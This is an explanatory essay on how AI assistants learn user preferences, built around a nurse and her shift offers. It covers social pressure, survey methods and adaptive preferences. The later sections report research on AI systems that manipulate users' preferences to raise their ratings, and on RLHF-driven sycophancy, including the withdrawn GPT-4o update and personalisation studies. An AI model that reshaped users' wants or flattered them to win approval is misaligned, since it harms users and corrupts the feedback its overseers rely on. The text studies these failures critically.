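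These students weren't hiding anything, so answering privately would not have changed what they said. If Nadia's problem is like theirs, and she doesn't want to be the only nurse resting while the others work, letting her decline secretly won't solve it. The assistant would have to ask whether she would like fewer nights if everyone had fewer, and the hospital would have to act once enough nurses said yes.

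### Adding pressure to the choice model

When the problem is being watched, the noisy choice model needs one more term:

ln(P(accept) / P(decline)) = β × (u + w × v)

Here *u* is how much more Nadia values accepting than declining when her colleagues can't see her answer, *w* is the pressure from them, and *v* is 1 if they can see it and 0 if they can't. Suppose the hospital has now made enough private offers to show that she accepts 30 per cent of them, compared with 80 per cent of public ones. With β = 1, the private offers give u = ln(3/7), or about −0.85. The public offers give u + w = ln 4, or about 1.39. The pressure *w* is the difference, about 2.23. She would rather decline, but the pressure is strong enough that she accepts most public offers.

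Without the private offers, the assistant would know only that *u* and *w* add up to 1.39.

| Private preference *u* | Pressure *w* | Public offers accepted | Private offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0 | 1.39 | 80% | 50% |
| −0.85 | 2.23 | 80% | 30% |

Public offers cannot distinguish these rows, however many are made, and even private offers take time to do so. If Nadia had accepted six out of twenty private offers, her true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 52 per cent, which barely settles whether she prefers to decline.

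The calculation assumes that β is the same in both settings, but people may choose more carefully when others are watching. A change in β can change the size of a preference but not its sign, so it could not turn −0.85 into +1.39. If Nadia had accepted 60 per cent of private offers, greater care in public could explain the whole difference, and the assistant would have no proof of pressure.

The shifts offered privately must also be like those offered publicly. If the manager sends private messages only about the shifts nobody wants, the estimate of *u* will be too low, so chance should decide which offers are private. Private messages hide answers only from colleagues, so any pressure from the manager is still included in the −0.85. Separating it would require answers that she can't see either.

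### Asking without exposing the person

The simplest protection is to let people answer privately. In the Riyadh sessions the men answered on their own phones, with every other chair turned round so that nobody could read a neighbour's screen. The local surveyors had the men's names but not their answers. The researchers received the answers with only the last three digits of each man's phone number, which was enough to match most of the men to their answers months later. But this kind of privacy hides only the answer, not what people do afterwards. A husband could sign his wife up without anyone knowing, but the neighbours would notice if she then went out to work. Nadia's colleagues will also notice on Thursday that she is not on the ward. The hospital could partly protect her by withdrawing a few offers at random, so that an absence no longer proved a refusal, but it would then have more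 shifts to fill.

A list experiment hides each person's answer inside a total. Half the nurses see three statements, about parking, uniforms and the canteen, and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus "I would like fewer nights". If the averages are 1.5 and 1.8, about 30 per cent of nurses want fewer nights. Bursztyn and colleagues used this method in their national survey and found 80 per cent support for women working outside the home. Direct questioning gave a similar result, which suggests that people answered the anonymous direct question honestly. List experiments are less precise than direct questions. With 100 nurses in each half, and totals that typically vary by about one statement, the margin of error is about 28 percentage points, compared with about 6 for asking all 200 directly. The method also fails to hide the answer of a nurse who agrees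 with all four statements.

Randomised response can be used to ask a respondent whether she would like fewer nights. She flips a coin that only she sees, says yes whatever she thinks if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. Suppose 65 per cent say yes. Heads account for 50 of those percentage points, so the other 15 come from the half who told the truth. This suggests that 30 per cent of respondents (15 out of 50) want fewer nights. A yes doesn't show that a particular respondent wants fewer nights, because only 30 out of every 65 who say it do. A no is always sincere, so the question has to be worded to make yes the awkward answer.

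This method needs more than four times as many people as a direct question for the same precision, and it relies on them to follow an odd instruction. If one in ten of those who toss heads can't bring themselves to say yes, the yes rate falls to 60 per cent and the estimate drops from 30 to 20 per cent.

Researchers can also ask about invented people. In a factorial survey, respondents judge short descriptions, called vignettes, whose details vary at random. Nadia might rate how reasonable it is for various nurses to refuse a shift, and her ratings would show which details matter to her. She reveals less about herself this way than by answering a direct question. The method can work for one person if she gives enough ratings, but what she thinks is reasonable for someone else may not be what she wants for herself.

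Simulating nurses' answers with a language model might seem easier, but it could repeat the distortion that the hospital was trying to remove. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of substitution by giving four factorial surveys to people and to eleven language models. The models reproduced people's biases only in part and sometimes reversed them. The vignettes in these surveys reduce social desirability bias in people, but models trained to follow instructions still tended to give the socially desirable answer.

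### When the assistant is part of the audience

List experiments and randomised response produce an estimate for a group. That would help the hospital decide whether to change the rota, but Nadia's assistant has to decide about Nadia. It could start from the group figure or ask her the coin question repeatedly, but it can't learn what she wants without removing her deniability towards the assistant itself. Someone who wants fewer nights says yes every time, while someone who doesn't will say no about half the time. If the assistant first puts the chance that Nadia wants fewer nights at 30 per cent, five yeses in a row raise it to 93 per cent.

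So it matters who else can see what Nadia tells the assistant. She may find it easier to be frank with a program than with her manager, since the program won't repeat what she says to colleagues. But if the hospital owns the assistant and can read its records, telling it is close to telling her manager. She may hold back even if nobody ever reads the records, because pressure depends on what she believes others can see. People's willingness to confide in a chatbot at home would be a poor guide to what she will tell her employer's software.

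An assistant that infers her preference without asking also creates a privacy risk, because an estimate that *u* is −0.85 and *w* is 2.23 is a record that she dislikes the work and fears her colleagues, which she has never told anyone. A safer design would keep that estimate on her device, send the hospital only "unavailable", and delete the reasoning behind it. The hospital would then lose information it could use to fix the rota, unless it also ran an anonymous survey.

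### What if approval is part of what she wants?

People want approval and belonging for their own sake, and Kuran's theory counts reputation as a real source of utility. A nurse who takes a shift because she wants to be someone her colleagues can rely on is acting on her own values. Some of the pressure on Nadia may therefore reflect what she really wants, and −0.85 may not be her full preference.

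The choice model cannot settle this, because *w* could be a penalty for declining in public or a reward for accepting in public. The table gives the value of each option, with declining in private set to 0.

| | Penalty for refusing | Reward for accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Accept in public | −0.85 | +1.39 |
| Decline in public | −2.23 | 0 |
| Accept in private | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| Decline in private | 0 | 0 |

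Both columns predict that Nadia accepts 80 per cent of public offers and 30 per cent of private ones. If refusing brings a penalty, a private channel raises the value of her best option from −0.85 to 0. If accepting brings a reward, making every offer private lowers that value from 1.39 to 0, so an assistant that hid her choices to relieve her of pressure would take away credit she enjoys. The assistant could find out which case applies by letting her decide, offer by offer, whether colleagues can see her answer. She would choose privacy if she fears a penalty and visibility if she enjoys the credit. This works only if colleagues don't learn that she asked for privacy, since they might take the request as a refusal.

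Rasmusen raises a harder case, in which people learn what they want from one another. A group in a Korean restaurant may let one person choose the dishes because they trust that person's judgement more than their own. They aren't hiding what they would rather eat, and if asked separately, each would guess. A new nurse may copy experienced colleagues for the same reason, and she would then accept as many shifts in private as in public.

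Kuran describes how a whole society could come to support sincerely what an earlier generation only pretended to support. People who hide a preference also have to hide their reasons for it, so criticism of existing arrangements disappears from public conversation and their children grow up without hearing it. On a ward where the senior nurses stopped complaining about night shifts twenty years ago, today's nurses might have no objections to report, even through a private channel.

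## What if people want little because they have had little?

Privacy helps an assistant find a preference that someone is hiding, but it doesn't help when a nurse has stopped wanting free evenings. Suppose that, unlike in the earlier example, Nadia accepts 80 per cent of both private and public offers. The assistant can then largely rule out pressure from her colleagues. It will estimate that accepting is worth 1.39 more to her than declining, and the estimate will be the same whether she has always liked nights or came to like them because the hospital never offered her much else.

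Philosophers and economists have argued since the 1980s about how to recognise an adaptive preference and what is wrong with having one. Some object to how the preference formed, and others to what it leads the person to accept.

### The fox and the grapes

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who can't reach a bunch of grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Women and Human Development*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum points out that his account is narrow. On Elster's definition, a preference is adaptive only if the person first wanted something and then stopped wanting it through a process she neither controlled nor noticed. This excludes people who deliberately train themselves to want less and people whom others have manipulated. It also excludes learning from experience, because the effects of learning usually last,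 whereas an adaptive preference tends to reverse when circumstances do, as when a person prefers the city while living there and the country after moving to it.

Suppose Nadia used to ask for Friday evenings off, stopped after the hospital turned her down several times, and now says Fridays never mattered to her. This fits the fable of the fox and the grapes, but it wouldn't if she had instead set out to enjoy working nights so that she could pay for a course.

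Elster also argues that if someone wants to do something and is free either to do it or not to do it, necessity can't have shaped the want. An assistant could easily apply this test by checking whether Nadia can decline. But the test concerns her freedom now, and she may have formed the preference years ago, when she had no choice. If a hospital gave every nurse the right to refuse night shifts, those who already wanted to work nights would immediately pass the test, although their wants hadn't changed.

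Nussbaum objects that Elster's definition also covers harmless adjustments. Children give up wanting to fly like birds. She once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and most people who are five feet four stop hoping to play professional basketball. Like the fox, they gave up these wishes because they couldn't fulfil them, and they are probably better off. Elster had in mind cases such as feudalism, which kept people from aspiring to political equality. Nussbaum argues that he can't distinguish such cases from the harmless ones without saying which goods people have a right to.

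### Sen and the Calcutta survey

In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, the economist Amartya Sen (1987) considers people who may never have wanted what they lack. Deprived groups may be used to inequality, unaware that society could change, or without hope that it will. He writes that "cutting desires to shape" then makes good sense, because it saves people from disappointment. But it also means that their deprivation barely shows in any measure of happiness or satisfied desire, even when they are underfed.

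Sen adds that wanting little can leave a person with less. He describes family life as a mixture of cooperation and bargaining, and argues that the less weight someone gives her own well-being when she thinks about her interests, the worse the deal she gets. The same could happen to Nadia if her assistant took her modest wishes as its instructions when negotiating the rota with her colleagues' assistants.

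Nussbaum retells Sen's example of a 1944 survey near Calcutta, just after a famine in Bengal. Surveyors from the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health asked people, including many widows and widowers, about their health. Among widowers, 45.6 per cent described it as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows. No widows chose "indifferent", the more subjective word. Yet widows tended to be especially badly off for food and health care. Sen concluded that people who quietly accept deprivation express less dissatisfaction, and that adding up satisfaction builds this distortion into the result.

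This striking gap doesn't measure adaptation. The claim that the widows were in worse health rests on what was generally true of Indian widows, and Nussbaum cites no medical examination of the women who answered. Some may have known they were ill but thought it improper to complain to an official, which would be preference falsification. The widowers may also account for part of the gap, since Nussbaum remarks that privileged people can feel unusually discontented after losing whoever pampered them. A health rating also isn't a preference. The original report appears to be Lal and Seal (1949), *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*, which is the first place to check how many widows the surveyors questioned and who else was in the room.

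The survey shows that an argument of this kind needs evidence that doesn't depend on people's answers. Sen can say that the widows' answers were misleading only because there are facts about nutrition and disease to check them against.

### What is the preference for?

Nussbaum therefore starts from a list of central capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do or be, such as eating properly and living free from violence. She thinks existing preferences are a bad basis for a country's fundamental principles when they lead people to accept going without these capabilities.

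Nussbaum illustrates her account with two Indian women. Jayamma did heavier work than the men at a brick kiln for lower pay. She didn't protest, because she thought that was how things were and would remain. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She hated the violence all along, so her wants had adapted less than Jayamma's, but she didn't yet think that she had a right to be free of it. Nussbaum says such women may have to discover both that their situation is bad and, separately, that they are entitled to a better one. A woman who has discovered only the first might tell an AI assistant that she is unhappy but not ask it for anything.

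The list sets out what people should be able to do but leaves them free not to do it. For example, someone with enough food can still choose to fast. On this view, Nadia can choose nights every week, as long as she could have had the evenings.

| Case | Does Elster's account fault it? | Does Nussbaum's? |
|---|---|---|
| A short man stops wanting to play professional basketball | Yes | No |
| A feudal tenant gives up hoping for political equality | Yes | Yes |
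| Jayamma has never wanted equal pay | No, because she had no earlier wish to give up | Yes |
| Nadia has never had free evenings and doesn't want them | No, for the same reason | Only if she is going without something basic, such as sleep |

The philosopher Serene Khader combines the two approaches in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), a book about development work. For her, a preference is adaptive if it meets three conditions:

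- It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
- She formed it in conditions that don't support flourishing.
- She might well change it if she examined it and lived in better conditions.

Khader calls her method a deliberative perfectionist approach. It is perfectionist because it relies on a view of what is good for people, which she keeps vague enough for people from different cultures to share. It is deliberative because an aid worker who suspects an adaptive preference has to discuss it with the people concerned, who may show that the worker has misunderstood their lives. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) supports this approach but argues that the term "adaptive preference" covers several states, and that how development workers should intervene depends on which state a person is in.

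Deprivation can also make people want more. Nussbaum discusses a man whose case the philosopher Richard Brandt took from a newspaper advice column. The man had grown up fatherless in the Depression and become quite wealthy, but was so anxious to save for old age that he ate stale bread and bought second-hand clothes. Laboratory rats that have gone without food similarly hoard it once it is plentiful. An assistant therefore can't correct for a hard past by assuming that everyone who has had one wants more than they show.

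### Dividing ten hours of help

Adaptation does the most harm when a machine divides something according to how strongly people want it. Suppose the hospital can pay an agency nurse to cover ten hours of shifts a week, and an AI assistant divides those hours between Nadia and her colleague Ruth. Both are equally tired and would benefit equally. But Ruth came from a ward where she had most evenings free and badly wants them back, while Nadia has learned to want less. From what they say and choose, the assistant estimates that *x* hours are worth 3√x to Ruth and *y* hours are worth √y to Nadia. The square roots mean that each extra hour is worth less than the one before.

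The assistant maximises 3√x + √y, where x is Ruth's hours, y is Nadia's, and x + y = 10. At the best split, a little more time must be worth the same to both nurses, or moving time from one to the other would raise the total. A little more time is worth 3/(2√x) per hour to Ruth and 1/(2√y) per hour to Nadia. These values are equal when √x = 3√y, or x = 9y, so Ruth gets nine hours and Nadia gets one.

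Nadia wants the help a third as much as Ruth does but gets only a ninth as many hours, because with these functions the hours are proportional to the square of the weights. By the assistant's own measure, this split scores 10 points, against 8.9 for an equal split. But if both nurses really gain 3√h from *h* hours of help, the assistant's split is worth 9 points to Ruth and 3 to Nadia, or 12 in total. Five hours each would have been worth 6.7 points to each of them, or 13.4 in total.

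A designer could rescale the estimates so that ten hours count for the same amount whoever gets them. The assistant would then give each nurse five hours, which is right in this case. An equal split would be wrong if Ruth wanted the help three times as much because she had three small children at home and needed it more. The estimates would be the same in both cases, so the assistant needs evidence of need that doesn't depend on how much the nurses want help, such as how long each one sleeps. Asking them how happy they are would not provide it. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that adaptation is often given as a reason for rejecting happiness as an account of well-being.

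### Telling an adapted taste from a settled one

Old rotas could help the assistant understand Nadia's 80 per cent. If she had free evenings for five years on another ward and then asked for nights, adaptation is a poor explanation. If she used to ask for Fridays off and stopped after the hospital refused several times, adaptation is a better explanation. But if she never had free evenings and never asked for them, the rotas can't show whether she has adapted, because the lifelong habituation Sen describes involves no earlier wish for the assistant to find.

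The assistant may learn more from her response to a new option. It started with a 50 per cent probability that she likes night shifts and a 20 per cent probability that her taste is adapted. Ruling out pressure raises these to 71 and 29 per cent. Suppose the hospital guarantees her two free evenings a week for two months, then makes ten more private offers of night shifts. If her taste is settled, she still has an 80 per cent chance of accepting each offer. If it is adapted, and having the evenings makes her want them, the chance falls to 40 per cent. The table gives the probability of adaptation after the ten offers. In case two months is too short, the last column assumes that the free evenings would not change the choices of half of the people with adapted tastes.

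| Offers accepted | If everyone with an adapted taste responds | If only half do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 95% | 90% |
| 8 of 10 | 1% | 17% |

A change in her behaviour is therefore strong evidence of adaptation in either column, but the lack of a change is much weaker evidence against adaptation if some people need longer than two months to change.

Even a change could also be due to the endowment effect. Nussbaum cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on this effect, in which people value the same item more when they own it and might have to give it up than when they could buy it. A nurse with a settled liking for nights might therefore hold on to her new evenings, and her acceptance rate would fall although she had never adapted to anything.

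Nussbaum's own evidence from rural India raises a similar difficulty. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, she talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about their conditions and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and she reports that they would not choose to return to their old way of life. Their view carries extra weight because they now know both ways of living. But the programme set out to change their attitudes, so it partly shaped what they want now, just as poverty partly shaped what they wanted before. Nussbaum can still call the change an improvement, because malnutrition is bad for people whatever they think of it. We would need to know more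 about Nadia before saying the same of night shifts.

### How AI researchers have used the idea

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel (2020), a researcher at DeepMind, raises three objections to building AI that serves revealed preferences. One is that people with few opportunities may want less because they mistakenly believe they are entitled to no more. A machine that served such preferences would be acting on data that reflect entrenched discrimination. Gabriel also objects that people sometimes prefer things that harm them, because they are misinformed, addicted, too focused on the present or intent on hurting themselves. The third objection is that people have preferences about how others live, some of them malicious, and a machine that counted these automatically could restrict other people's freedom.

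The objections call for different remedies. Better information would prevent some harmful choices, and designers could tell an assistant to ignore one nurse's wish that another work every Christmas. Neither measure would do much for people who have adapted to having little. Gabriel notes that a fully informed person who reasons well about how to get what she wants may still want almost anything. Nadia, for example, could know all the research on shift work and still prefer nights.

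Adaptation, like social pressure, doesn't average out across people the way careless mistakes do. If all the nurses on the ward have adapted to the same rota, pooling their choices makes Nadia's look typical.

More recently, Kanwal and Tran (2026) question whether people have unadapted preferences at all. In *Constructive Alignment*, they draw on psychology and economics to argue that people construct their preferences through experience, tools and other people, and even through the questions researchers use to measure them. They cite feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want from work and care, how much risk they accept and how readily they obey or speak up for themselves. If they are right, an assistant can't treat adaptation as it treated pressure from colleagues. It could estimate what Nadia wants without an audience by subtracting the pressure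 term *w* from the choice model, but it can't remove the effect of her whole working life in the same way, because she would have no preferences about night shifts without some history of work and rest. It could at most compare what she wants now with what she would want after a different history, and would then need a reason to trust one more than the other.

Ruan (2026) warns in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that AI systems may become very good at satisfying wants that they helped to create or narrow. The paper proposes a different measure, which values systems by how much they add to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, with critical thresholds at which gains of one kind can't make up for losses of another. A simple version for the two nurses would guarantee each at least four hours of relief. Ruth would then get six hours and Nadia four, and the total by the assistant's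 original measure would fall from 10 to 9.3. Ruan deliberately gives no formula and leaves measurement to later work, so someone would still have to decide why the minimum should be four hours rather than two or five.

### Is adapting always a mistake?

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many preferences people have fitted to their options are fully rational and worth pursuing. People come to love the town where they found work and lose interest in careers they could never have had. An assistant that discounted every such preference would have very few left to act on. Bruckner separates the good cases from the bad ones by asking whether the person endorses the preference. By this test, Nadia's assistant should not set aside her liking for night shifts just because she has had few options. It could, for example, tell her it has noticed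 that she stopped asking for Fridays off after the hospital's refusals, and ask whether she is still happy with her rota. Her answer would help, though her limited options may also have shaped what she endorses.

Some apparent adaptive preferences involve no change in what people want. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* describes a mother who can't feed her daughter and realises that the girl's survival depends on marrying a man with money. The paper argues that forced trade-offs like this aren't adaptive preferences, which it takes to be psychological traits. Many writers would disagree, because the mother seems to choose something that keeps her family oppressed. But she may want what any parent wants and have no good way to get it. Similarly, if Nadia takes night shifts because day shifts wouldn't cover her rent, she hasn't adapted in this sense. An assistant could help her by finding better-paid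 day work, but trying to revive her interest in free evenings would waste her time.

### Disabled people and the right to be believed

Outsiders often expect disabled people to be much less satisfied with their lives than disabled people say they are. Some philosophers explain the difference by saying that disabled people have adapted to their circumstances. Elizabeth Barnes objects in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) that this explanation is circular. Contentment is suspicious only if people are content with something that is bad for them, and whether disability is bad for people is the point in dispute. The same reasoning would let a hostile majority dismiss nearly any minority's account of its own life. In a society that pitied gay people, for example, others could dismiss their happiness as adaptation.

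Barnes's objection counts against treating every unusual body or life as a deprivation. A designer who put hearing on a list of central capabilities, for example, could produce an assistant that discounted a deaf user's satisfaction and kept suggesting treatments when she had asked for captions. The objection does not undermine Sen's argument about the widows, because almost everyone agrees that hunger and untreated illness are bad for people. Disabled people can also have adaptive preferences about how others treat them. A wheelchair user may have stopped expecting to get into the local library. An assistant can believe her when she says she is content with her body and still tell her if the law requires the library to provide a ramp.

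Calling a preference adaptive can also deny people a say in the matters that concern them most. Nussbaum reports the charge that feminists who criticise women's existing wishes are being "totalitarian" by telling real women what is good for them. She replies that tradition and intimidation can also manipulate people's liking for basic freedoms, so refusing to criticise any preference may serve democracy worse than criticising some. She still holds that what people desire counts for something because they desire it, since they are "active and striving beings". Terlazzo argues that this is not enough, because Nussbaum's account gives people one form of recognition respect (the respect owed to anyone simply as a person) but withholds another that any acceptable account must include.

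The danger is greater with a machine than with a philosopher, because the machine may act on its diagnosis without telling anyone. It would also be easy to build a machine that nobody could argue with. Nadia would say that nights suit her whether she had always liked them or had adapted to them, so her saying it is no evidence that she has adapted. An assistant that treated it as evidence would judge adaptation more likely each time she insisted. Any reason to doubt her has to come from elsewhere, such as her sleep, her old requests or what she did when she had a real alternative. She can see and dispute this evidence if the assistant shows it to her.

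## What happens when an assistant shapes the preferences it learns from?

The ward had already shaped what Nadia wants before she started using her assistant. The assistant may shape it further, because it decides which offers to show her first, what to tell her about them and how often to ask. The assistance games described earlier leave this out because they keep the person's reward parameter fixed.

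Suppose she rates her rota out of 10 each week, and the developer trains the assistant to maximise the total. She wants two free evenings a week, but the assistant can find only one, so she gives the rota 6. The assistant could spend four weeks sending her messages about extra pay and quiet wards. The messages annoy her and her ratings fall to 4 for those four weeks, but afterwards she no longer misses the second evening and gives the same rota 9. Over a year, the assistant gets 52 × 6 = 312 points if it leaves her wishes alone and 4 × 4 + 48 × 9 = 448 if it changes them.

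This can happen without anyone intending it. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned higher ratings, and changing what Nadia wants can raise her ratings as much as giving her a better rota. Her new ratings are also sincere, so she would report being satisfied in a survey at the end of the year.

### A decision process in which preferences move

Researchers usually describe a machine's choices over time with a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and one reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function change. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process keeps the states, S, and the machine's actions, A, and adds or changes three parts:

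- Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person could be in. Each one, θ, covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates events.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′, given where both are now and what the machine does.
- R(s, a, s′; θ) is the score that the person in state θ would give to one step.

The process represents influence by letting the machine's action affect the person's next θ. The same step can score differently under two values of θ, and the definition doesn't specify which score counts. Carroll and colleagues call a process normatively ambiguous if no single policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best according to every θ the person could reach.

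In their main example, a recommender system can show Bob a conspiracy theory or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob values seeing one at −100. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further one at +100. If the system does nothing, he returns to his natural state. Suppose Bob values doing nothing at 0 in both states, and the system shows him a conspiracy theory every day for ten days.

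- If each day's Bob scores that day, the total is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800.
- If the original Bob scores all ten days, the total is −1,000.
- If the final Bob scores all ten days, the total is +1,000.

The judgement that the second Bob is deluded and shouldn't count doesn't follow from the numbers. The same figures could describe a coaching app that gets someone to go running. She hates the first run and loves the later ones, but hates running again whenever she misses a day. Most people would be much happier with the app's influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone may not show which self a machine should serve.

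### Eight answers to whose preferences count

They compare eight notions of alignment, each of which gives authority to different selves. The table shows what each one recommends over the ten days if Bob starts in his natural state.

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | What the system does to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each day's Bob, for that day | Shows him conspiracy theories |
| Final reward | The last Bob, for every day | Shows him conspiracy theories |
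| Initial reward | The first Bob, for every day | Nothing |
| Myopic reward | Today's Bob, for today, with no thought for tomorrow | Nothing |
| Natural shifts reward | The Bob who would have existed without the system | Nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | Each day's Bob, provided that the system leaves his preferences to develop as they would have without it | Nothing |
| Privileged reward | One version of Bob that the designer picks | Depends on the designer |
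| ParetoUD | Every Bob, each of whom must do at least as well as under inaction | Nothing |

The first four each use the person's preferences at some point in time. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to real-time reward, because each click reflects the person's preferences at that moment. Final reward permits even more influence because the first Bob's objection no longer counts, so manipulating him would increase the reward even if the system had only one day.

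Optimizing initial reward protects Bob only because he started in his natural state. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would have kept him one and pulled him back whenever he recovered. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages those patterns. Optimizing initial reward can even drive someone away from the preferences being optimized. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that optimizes for his original preferences makes him a poet and keeps him one, although he now scores each step at −10.

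An assistant that maximizes myopic reward doesn't influence the natural Bob, because it loses 100 points by showing him the first conspiracy theory. But some kinds of influence are rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click before the user loses trust.

Natural shifts reward and constrained real-time reward both depend on how the person would have developed without the system. The first does not hold people to their original preferences, but it still makes Derek a poet, since he would have gone on wanting that without an assistant. The second forbids the system from changing how preferences develop, which leaves inaction as the only acceptable policy in most of the examples. Nadia's assistant could not tell her about a ward she had never tried if doing so might change her mind about nights.

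With privileged reward, the designer picks one self as the correct one, such as one who has overcome certain biases. This works well if the choice is good, but the designer has to defend it. Even a well-chosen self can want something that changes the person, as Derek did.

ParetoUD combines two conditions. The policy must be unambiguously desirable (the "UD"), meaning that every possible self rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among such policies, the machine must choose one that it cannot improve for one self without making it worse for another. Correcting a mistake in Nadia's payslip would pass, because every version of her wants to be paid properly. Few other actions might pass, and Kanwal and Tran object that in real settings ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing.

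So each notion either permits influence that the person may not want or is too cautious to be much use. Carroll and colleagues show this with small examples, which prove that each notion can fail but not that every future notion will. They also assume that the machine already knows every θ and how people move between them. A real assistant would have to learn both, and even then it would still have to choose between the person's selves.

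### Sycophancy and the ratings behind it

RLHF most closely resembles final reward, since annotators rate an answer after reading it. Training therefore rewards flattery or a confident tone if it makes annotators think better of the answer. One result is sycophancy, in which an assistant tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic.

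The usual explanation for sycophancy is that annotators like being agreed with. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this on three public collections of human ratings. They counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user. In a check on 299 examples, its judgement of whether agreement was inappropriate matched that of most human judges 92 per cent of the time.

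| Collection | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Difference | Difference when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

On average, people preferred agreement only slightly, and the two answers they compared often agreed with the user equally. In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, the preference was stronger for valid factual claims, where agreement is appropriate, than for invalid moral ones. Chatbot Arena, where members of the public choose between two models' answers, showed the opposite pattern. Community Alignment instead recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The pressure to agree therefore depends on who rates the answers, what they are asked and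 which claims they see.

A small average preference for agreement can still matter, because a model trained to maximise its score will choose the more agreeable answer whenever it scores even slightly higher. If many of the claims it sees in training are valid, a model could also learn that agreeing raises its score, and then agree with invalid claims too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on the three collections, so they could not measure how much of the raters' preference ends up in a model's behaviour.

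They did train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using another language model as the judge. They picked 20 admirable values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, such as empathy and supportiveness, and had a model write marking instructions for each. The judge's instructions for social harmony were to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, against 36.9 per cent for models trained towards the opposite values. The gap had been 0.3 percentage points at step 10. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in both directions, so the experiment shows that badly worded instructions can cause sycophancy but not how often they do.

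The largest effect came from personalisation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user immediately before a message designed to elicit inappropriate agreement. Such agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average and increased in every model, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. When a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message, the total increase fell to 2.4 points. If Nadia's assistant keeps a note that she takes pride in coping with nights, the note may make it more likely to agree that a sixth night in a row is fine.

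The profiles were synthetic and each model wrote only one reply to each message, so the study measures how readily models give in, but not whether users change as a result. Cheng and colleagues address that question in a 2026 *Science* paper, cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, and report that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to act for others' benefit and more dependent on the AI. Dependence is especially worrying for preference learning because developers may take people coming back more often as proof that the assistant serves them well.

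### How an assistant could hold people in the past

An assistant could also affect people by treating them as the person they used to be. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of this. It represents a person's values as a point that moves over time. To see how it works, imagine a single scale on which Nadia is at 0 if she puts extra income first and at 1 if she puts rest first. At each step, two numbers change:

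new M = M + λ(V − M)

new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V) + c(N − V) + random variation

V is Nadia's position and M is the assistant's estimate of it. E is the position that would serve her best in present conditions, and N is the average position of the people she knows. The first rule moves M towards V at rate λ. The second moves V towards M, E and N at rates α, w and c respectively.

Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but they acknowledge that the term is unusual and that α can also be read as the assistant's influence. An assistant with a high α acts consistently with its picture of the user, and its advice draws her back towards that picture, which comes from her past.

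Suppose that E moves steadily by *v* at each step, perhaps because Nadia's father is gradually becoming more ill and she needs more rest. Leaving out social influence and random variation, she ends up this far behind:

lag = (v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

The assistant's estimate trails her by v/λ. With the paper's default settings for the other quantities (λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and *v* = 0.002), the results are:

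| Alignment strength α | Nadia's distance behind conditions | Assistant's distance behind Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The last column shows what Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. In their model, the chance that someone uses the assistant is exp(−γ × d²), where *d* is the distance between her values and its estimate of them, and γ measures how much a mismatch puts her off. The distance is 0.02 in every row, which gives a 99.8 per cent chance of use at their default γ of 5. Nadia trusts the assistant because it seems to understand her, even when her values and its estimate of them both lag far behind her circumstances.

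Sycophancy makes the trap harder to escape by hiding the mismatch. At a distance of 0.5, she would normally use the assistant 29 per cent of the time. If flattery hid 80 per cent of the squared distance, she would use it 78 per cent of the time.

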